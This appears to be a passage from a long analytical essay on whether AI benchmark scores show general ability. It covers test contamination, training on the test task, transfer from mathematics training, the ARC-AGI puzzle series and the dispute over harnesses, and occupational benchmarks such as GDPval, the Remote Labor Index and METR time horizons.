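They have good evidence for the second step. GLUE's designers, who were building a once-popular benchmark of general language understanding, asked colleagues for ideas and narrowed the 30 proposals they received using practical criteria such as licences and data formats. The benchmark did not systematically cover negation or how context changes what a speaker means. ImageNet, its counterpart for vision, took its categories from an existing dictionary database. About 45% of its images came from the United States and 1% from China.

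In January 2021, Microsoft called a better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, but for broader questions they recommend other methods, such as analysing errors and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

One reply is that a test doesn't have to include every task. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate the views of millions to within about three percentage points. Similarly, 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a list of a million would give a good estimate of a system's success rate on the whole list. Chemistry exams also have a finite number of questions, and they can still measure a student's knowledge of chemistry.

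This reply defeats the argument only where someone can list everything the sample is meant to represent. Pollsters can sample from an electoral roll, but there is no complete list of the tasks people might give an AI system, and new ones keep appearing. Researchers can fix poor selection by sampling from an inventory of work activities, for instance, but the result would then apply only to that inventory.

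Zhou and colleagues accept much of this in their supplement, where they agree that no fixed benchmark can represent all the uses of a language model. They respond by measuring abilities instead of average success. If a small set of abilities governs performance on all tasks, a battery doesn't need to include every task, as long as it is varied enough to measure those abilities and there is a way to determine what a new task demands. The third step of Raji and colleagues' argument would then no longer support their conclusion.

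The ADeLe results partly support this possibility. The assessor's AUROC of 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks is well above chance, so the battery carries information about tasks it doesn't contain. But when a question the model fails is paired with one it gets right, the assessor gives the failed question the better chance of success about a quarter of the time. The new benchmarks also resembled the old ones, since all used text and came from the same selection of research benchmarks. The assessor was not tested on tasks outside research benchmarks.

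Accurate predictions of a model's performance do not show that the model is general. An assessor that correctly forecasts a model's failure at every unfamiliar task has excellent predictive validity, but those failures are evidence that the model is not general. A broad score supports a claim of generality only if it correctly predicts success on new tasks.

People outside AI research could choose the tasks for a stricter test. A court clerk, a farm adviser and a pharmacist might each supply a hundred written problems from their work. The researchers would rate the demands of each problem and publish a prediction for it before running the model. Rating a task requires only its text, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses ADeLe's ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. If these predictions were much better than ones based on the model's average accuracy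 for the clerk's and the farm adviser's problems, Raji and colleagues' conclusion would be hard to maintain for written work. If they were no better, adding another hundred academic subjects to the battery would be unlikely to help.

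## Experiments on preparation, transfer and unfamiliar tasks

A model can do well on a test because it has the ability being tested, or because its developer prepared it for that test. Accurate predictions on other tests don't show which explanation is right, since the developer may have prepared it for those too. An experiment can help by changing one thing, such as what a model has practised, and measuring how much its score changes.

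Psychologists who study animals have long taken preparation into account. Before they credit an animal with an ability, they consider its previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus, as *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains. The same problem arises with machines. If two agents differ in both their learning algorithms and their training material, either could explain a difference in their test results, so the test compares only the combinations of algorithm and material. Commercial language models differ in both respects, and their makers rarely publish the training material.

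### Rewriting the questions

The simplest experiment on contamination changes a question's details without changing its difficulty. For example, the GSM8K problem about 180 children and $3,900 could instead use 240 children, a boy-to-girl ratio of 7 to 5, and $4,200. The answer changes from $52 to $30, so a model that has only memorised the original would get the new version wrong.

Suppose a model has memorised a random share m of the old questions and can solve a share p of new ones. Its score on the old test is then

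m + (1 − m) × p.

A small drop in a strong model's score on new questions can reflect a lot of contamination, because the model could have solved most of the memorised questions anyway. A model that scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones must have memorised half the old test. A weak model that solves only 20% of the new questions would gain the same ten points by memorising an eighth of it.

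Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI ran this experiment in 2024, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Those models are now obsolete, and the design has a limitation that matters more today. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar problems, its score will rise equally on the old and new questions, so comparing the two won't reveal the training.

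### Preparation without copied questions

Developers can also search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases. Such a search can find copied or paraphrased questions, but it won't flag a new problem that exercises the same skill.

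*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how far a developer can go without copying anything. The method works in three steps:

1. Convert a sample of web documents and more than 14,000 benchmark questions into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. Score each document by how closely it resembles the benchmark questions.
3. Train a small program to predict these scores for every document available, then train the language model on the documents with the highest scores.

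Even the top documents score only about 0.5 for similarity to the nearest benchmark question, where 1 is the closest possible match. Models trained on these documents still improve at the target tasks.

Selecting training data to suit a test weakens the inference from a broad score to general ability. If a developer chooses data to match the 57 subjects of MMLU, good results in all 57 are weaker evidence of ability in other subjects. The practice isn't cheating, since a student who reads the right books for an exam does learn the subject.

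### The same preparation for every model

In *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". They propose giving every model the same extra training before the test instead of guessing how much preparation each has had. Invented scores for an older and a newer model illustrate what they were looking for.

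| | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| After equal training, if the lead came from preparation | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| After equal training, if the lead came from ability | 72% | 80% | 8 points |

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" argues that one family of models can look superior to another only because it has trained more on the test task. Some apparently sudden jumps in ability, which researchers had attributed to model size, also gradually disappeared as models trained on the task.

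Their method requires suitable training examples for each benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids this by preparing models on the test itself. Each model first trains on one randomly chosen question, then on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success. In the usual form of this technique, the model answers each question many times without being given the correct answer, and is rewarded for responses that match its most common answer.

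The researchers ranked models on GSM8K and on MathQA, another test of mathematical word problems. The two rankings agreed much better after the practice, so some of the earlier disagreement had come from unequal familiarity with the tests rather than different abilities. Unequal familiarity may also contribute to the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found between benchmarks of the same concept. Profiles call for caution for the same reason, because a low score in one subarea could reflect an unfamiliar format.

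Equal practice doesn't remove the effects of years of unequal training, though. A model that gains more from the same practice may also be a better learner, which counts in its favor under Chollet's definition. Because the method changes a model's parameters, outsiders can't apply it to leading commercial models whose parameters are secret. It is still unknown how much preparation contributes to those models' rankings in 2026.

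### How far training in mathematics spreads

If a model needs separate training for each area, we can infer little from its skill in one area about its skill in others, so it matters whether training in one area improves the rest. The "deep" reading of the correlations between abilities predicts that it should, while the "contingent" reading predicts that it mostly won't. The obvious experiment is to train a model in one area and test it in others.

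The result of a transfer experiment depends on how similar the domains are. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark, has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. It spreads simple rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test tasks. If the test repeated a training procedure exactly, an agent could succeed by copying a template. If the test had nothing in common with the training, failure would not show that the agent was unable to learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance what knowledge should transfer and what will change.

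*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) applied the idea to mathematics. The researchers tested models given extra training in mathematics on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding, planning and logic, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as holding a conversation about a text or following instructions. They devised an index of transfer that relates the change in other domains to the change in mathematics. In a simple version of such an index, a model that improves by 20% in mathematics and 5% in coding has a transfer of 0.25 to coding. If it gets 4% worse at following instructions, its transfer there is −0.2.

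The researchers examined more than 20 open models, and most of those that had become good at mathematics had not transferred those gains to other kinds of task. Companies had trained these models in different ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B only on mathematics by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the answer is right.

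Models trained with reinforcement learning also improved outside mathematics, while those trained by imitation often got worse at many other tasks, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Imitation changed the models' internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, which may explain the forgetting. Two models could therefore make the same gain on a mathematics test while one became more broadly competent and the other less so, and only tests outside mathematics would show the difference.

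These were fairly small open models from 2025. Leading developers now train on many domains at once, so outsiders can't isolate what mathematics contributes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, argues that reasoning models can master a domain only if they already know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly during training. On this account, models still depend on task-specific training, but they now learn patterns of reasoning as well as answers. Training Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone produced some gains in other domains, which counts against the strictest version of this view. The experiment doesn't show that those gains would extend to a domain the model knew nothing about.

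### Puzzles that each have their own rule

Another way to limit the effect of preparation is to give models tasks that nobody could have practised. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt. Each puzzle in the original 2019 set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every object falls as if under gravity. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic notions such as what counts as an object.

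A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, but people often get it wrong. The 2024 H-ARC study, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) treats as a robust human baseline, covered all 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, and participants got about 64% right on average.

For years, AI systems did much worse. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of a private set of puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. Scores rose sharply from late 2024, when developers enabled models to reason at length before answering.

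ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and a typical puzzle takes people about five minutes. The designers tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two had solved, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In May 2025, the best models scored 3%, which the designers regarded as noise. By the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system built around Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its answers. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had cited scores below 20% as a sign that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning were independent challenges. The main evidence for that argument no longer holds, because models with broad knowledge now do well on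 both of the older puzzle sets.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions, and use them on increasingly difficult levels.

To guard against preparation, the designers published only 25 of the 135 games, made the private ones deliberately different, and checked how much any two games had in common. For example, if the programs that solve two games are 400 lines each, and a single 400-line program can solve both, the games are probably too similar. Random play should win a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

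The score depends on how efficiently a player learns. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)²,

with a small bonus for being faster than the person. A model that uses twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%.

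ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two finished it. The human baseline for the number of actions comes from the middle of those who completed a level, so people who gave up don't affect it. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but some gap between 100% and the average score follows from how the designers chose the games.

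Every leading model first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and small changes in the scoring could reorder them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 under the original rules, which compared models with the second-best of ten people. After the rules changed in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reaching 62.7% on 3 September.

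### The dispute over harnesses

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and access to tools.

ARC Prize originally wanted official scores without any special harness, and an experiment at Duke University supports that preference. Researchers there studied three public games, then built a harness for Opus 4.6 that supplied a strategy people had worked out. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the strategy did not carry over to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

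But according to OpenAI, the plain setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see recent moves and its own brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. A person under the same conditions would have to work out the game again before each move.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between actions and summarised old material to make room for new, instead of deleting it (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, provided that the settings and costs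 are clear.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. These are Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
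|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra does almost as well with no extended reasoning as with the maximum. With the Standard harness, it does better with reasoning set to "none" than to "low", possibly because a model with no private reasoning to lose puts more of its thinking into its notes. Whatever the cause, the Standard scores partly measure how well a model copes with losing its private reasoning.

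The Standard harness is still the right one for measuring progress between these models. Astra's 62.7% can be compared with Sol's 7.8%, but the popular comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The Provider Adapter result is the better guide to what a customer can do with Astra. It is also a fairer comparison with people, who kept their memories between moves. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this effectively human parity on the benchmark.

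EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two figures on 28 October. Newer models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* describes as the latest frontier model. The 62.7% figure is therefore best read as a minimum for what leading models can now do.

### Purchased skill or new learning

Someone who thinks that broad scores show only the effects of targeted training will say the same of these scores, and there is good evidence that this can happen. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC puzzles, for about four hours on one processor. Cognizant reports that it solved 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, more than the average person in the H-ARC study. The model can't hold a conversation or do any other job. It solved about 17% of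 the puzzles on ARC-AGI-2, which means that much of its skill did not transfer even to harder puzzles in the same format.

A large model's score could come partly from similar practice. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours as ARC files do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, though this doesn't establish how much the material contributed to its score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a cheap way to provide much more practice. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, a private test puzzle would rarely be very different from one the model had practised.

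Both Opus 5 and Astra came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, give some idea of how much that affected scores. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two rival models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

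Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but TNW reports that the two models tied on Artificial Analysis's broad Intelligence Index. Astra invented fewer facts and did better at long office tasks, but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Either ARC-AGI-3 measures an ability that the index mostly misses, or some of the gain is specific to this kind of game.

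The case for new learning is also strong. Astra had never seen the private games, so it could not have memorized their rules. In its notes, it recorded objects, positions and possible moves in a compact algebra that it invented as it played. A system that relied on trial and error would have needed many more actions than people, as the search programs in earlier contests did. Cognizant's model and the Duke harness show that preparation can produce high scores within a narrow range, but neither shows a system playing dozens of varied, unseen games more efficiently than people.

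Familiarity with the genre may still have helped. People who have played many video games also learn a new one faster, and we would call that transfer. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra can learn new rules in small, closed worlds, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar work in general. ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and lack the complexity of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

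An experiment could measure how much of a gain is specific to the benchmark. Suppose two teams each build a family of games, and researchers pick one family at random, publish examples from it, and keep the other family secret. At the start, models score 10% on unpublished games from both families. A year later, new models score 80% on unpublished games from the public family and 50% on the secret family. Of the 70-point gain, 40 points carried over to games whose format nobody could target, and the other 30 probably reflect preparation. Witness is a rough version of the secret family, but with only one person's collection, researchers can't distinguish the effect of preparation from a difference in the kinds of games.

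### How long new tasks stay new

Whether a task is new depends on what the test-taker has encountered before. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Kamradt objected to Pokémon as a test of learning because models had already been trained on text about it. GPT-5.6 Sol later beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. That is better evidence of learning, although the training data could have covered the first Slay the Spire.

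The ARC-AGI series shows how quickly a format can lose its novelty.

| Benchmark | Release | Early result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 90.4% (July) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7%, or 99.9% with the Provider Adapter (September) |

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. The last figure slightly overstates developers' speed, since three of the games had been public since July 2025. The times could be getting shorter because models are getting better at learning or because developers are getting faster at preparing them. If models are getting better at learning, successive models should do better on their first encounter with a new kind of test. That did not happen in March 2026,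 when models with high scores on many other benchmarks scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. However, the harness also lowered those first scores, so they understate what the models could have learned with their memories intact.

Replacing a test every few months is expensive. Developing ARC-AGI-3 involved trying 414 candidate games on 486 people to get 135 usable ones, and participation fees must have come to at least $56,000, not counting the cost of building the games. Testing a closed model also means sending the private games to its developer's computers, so each round carries a small risk of revealing them.

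Evaluators can learn more from each new set of games by testing both old and new models on it, with the same memory settings, before publishing any examples. No model would then have had a chance to prepare for the format. If newer models still learned the games in fewer actions, the improvement would be hard to attribute to preparation for that test.

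## Performance across occupations and in real work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 test whether a model can learn something new, but they don't test it on the work people do in their jobs. If high scores across many subjects are a sign of broad competence, the models with those scores should also do well at many kinds of job.

### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's attempt to test models on professional work. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as computer-based if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight for frequent and important tasks. Workers in the final 44 occupations, including social workers, film editors and real estate brokers, together earn about $3 trillion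 a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet and make sure it meets international standards. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and rank two or more unlabeled products. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its product beats or ties with the human expert's. Graders spent over an hour per comparison on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which product came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its name.

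Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models tested for the original paper, at 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so 74% is best treated as a minimum for today's record. OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on GDPval v2.

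In the original results, scores varied widely around the average, both by sector and by occupation. The best models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer.

GDPval's figures for a single occupation are very rough, though. Experts graded only five tasks per occupation, with nine comparisons for each model on each task. The standard error of a 50% win rate is about 7 percentage points if all 45 comparisons are independent, and about 22 points if the nine comparisons on each task always have the same result. GDPval can show that competence varies between occupations, but it can't reliably show whether a model is better at a social worker's tasks than at a film editor's.

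GDPval leaves out physical work, proprietary software, conversations with other people, and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge. Physical work alone is a large omission, since Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that the physical tasks robots can already do, mostly in limited settings, take up 34% of American working hours.

### Whole freelance projects

For the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought examples of past work from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The index has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another is to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects took people 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

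Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of the evaluators accept. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but chance alone could produce that much agreement because nearly all the early AI work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree 94% of the time.

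| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a report published by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. In November, Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 was next with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, a difference of one project.

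More time and better tools explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham point out that the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work before they submitted it. But Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9% on the same November leaderboard, so most of the latest increase probably comes from the model itself.

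Success still depends heavily on the kind of project. Models do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports, and finding and organising data. They do worst when many files have to be consistent, as in building plans or a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming projects often fail too, even though models do well on software benchmarks. The index excludes back-end programming, which leaves work such as games and websites, where clients also care how the result looks.

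Such work is hard to judge. One architecture project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered alongside was untextured and malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

### Why the levels differ so much

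In February 2026, the best models matched or beat experts on about three quarters of GDPval tasks and completed about one in 25 projects on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham compare these two benchmarks with APEX-Agents, which tests tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
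| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short text answers | Images, video, sound, 3D models |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what the task needs |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length doesn't explain the differences in scores well. Models score much lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks. Within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet it can write code in minutes that would take a person hours.

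The type of output explains more. Brand and Burnham describe models as generally weak at tasks that go beyond text, and the index contains many of these because its evaluators need output they can see or hear. Task selection also matters. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to be hard for models, so 30% may understate how well models would do on typical work in those professions.

For *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, where models had to find facts among thousands of files. The benchmark has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field, and a model that could do 15% of such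 tasks would still fail all 19 about once in 20 attempts. So the zeros are good evidence of weakness, but not of complete inability.

A model's percentage score on "real work" is meaningful only in relation to the tasks used to measure it. It is more informative to track scores on a fixed set of tasks over time, or to compare types of work on the same benchmark.

### Time horizons in different fields

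METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time that a task takes a skilled person when the model has an even chance of completing it. METR fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t)),

where h is the horizon, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic curve. The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. A model with a horizon of two hours would then succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

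People often need a model to succeed more than half the time. On the same curve, this model would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 24 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. Epoch AI gives reliability as one reason short tasks in the real economy can remain unautomated even when models have horizons of an hour or more.

METR's original tasks came almost entirely from software and research, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from the published scores of nine other benchmarks and data sets. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings,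 so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

Self-driving improved much more slowly. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its horizon, compared with about three months for models on mathematics contests. At those rates, the mathematics horizon would grow 16-fold in a year and the driving horizon 1.5-fold. Progress in both fields would count as broad improvement, even though the ratio between the two horizons would grow about tenfold.

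These estimates are noisy. METR often had to guess how long a task would take a person, and had to assume a value for β where a benchmark reported only one overall score. For questions about videos, the length of the video barely affected success, so a time horizon made little sense. The Remote Labor Index has the same problem. None of the benchmarks tested most of the skills needed in management or nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

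METR (2026) updated the software tasks in January, and the long-run trend stayed the same, with horizons doubling every seven months since 2019. The strongest models have since become too capable for the new set to measure well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. If the hardest part of a test were ten tasks of about ten hours each, then with a β of 0.6, a model that completed eight of them would have an estimated horizon of 50 hours, and one that completed nine would have a horizon of about 126 hours. If a model completed all ten, these tasks would set no upper limit on its estimated horizon. METR would need many much longer tasks to tell such models apart, and skilled people would have to spend days or weeks on each task to measure how long it takes.

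### What happens when people use the models

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the 2023 study behind the phrase "jagged frontier", measured people working with a model rather than a model working alone. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One of the study's two kinds of assignment consisted of 18 small tasks in developing and marketing a new product, which GPT-4 could do well. On this assignment, the consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without AI.

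In the other assignment, consultants had to solve a business problem by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. GPT-4 was bad at this problem, and many consultants evidently didn't notice its mistakes.

The researchers designed the second assignment so that GPT-4 would fail at it, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are in consulting. But it shows that experienced professionals who see a model do one task well may not be able to tell that it will fail at another. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026) notes that the study wasn't published in a journal until March 2026, when GPT-4 was long obsolete.

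*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more tasks than earlier work. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text tasks from the American O*NET list of occupations. Most progress was a "rising tide", a gradual improvement across many tasks at once. The researchers found little sign of "crashing waves", in which models suddenly master one narrow group of tasks while staying bad at others.

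Broad improvement across tasks is compatible with the large differences METR found between fields, since abilities can start far apart and all improve. It is fairly good evidence of breadth, because it would be hard to produce by training on a few popular benchmarks. However, Mertens and colleagues included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out many of the tasks on which models do worst. The improvement could also come from developers paying for training in many occupations separately.

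In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own institute's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the models had to find the relevant context themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. The share of tasks they completed could be lower, because a model can meet 65% of the requirements of every task without finishing any of them.

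Use at work is also uneven. Newsroom America summarises a December 2026 OpenAI study in which weekly requests per business user to the company's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold between April and November. Technical departments led, and use grew faster where benchmark scores had improved. This connects test scores with customers' choices, but OpenAI was studying its own product, and the number of requests doesn't measure how much work was completed.

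### Missing abilities or obstacles at work

By late 2025, leading models scored around 90% on MMLU-Pro's academic questions but less than 5% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The gap may exist because the academic tests don't measure some abilities the projects require, or because the models are capable enough but lack the right context, tools or permissions.

Asking whether a competent outsider would succeed with the same instructions, files and software helps explain a model's failure. If the outsider would succeed, the model probably lacks an ability, and if not, the obstacle is probably in the situation.

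The Remote Labor Index comes close to this comparison. Outside freelancers did the projects for pay, and reviewers checked that the instructions and files were complete. But the freelancers could use their own software, while the models had to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the models' inability to check their work and correct mistakes, especially in projects with interactive images or sound. Once the models had more time and better software, most of the remaining failures were probably due to a lack of ability. The rise to 41.3% supports this, since newer models completed many more projects though the projects were no easier.

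Other failures have little to do with intelligence. In OSWorld, one of METR's computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its designers examined. On GDPx, safety filters limited some models' performance in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of third. Cost can be an even bigger obstacle. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States but compete with human labour on price for only 0.3% of job tasks.

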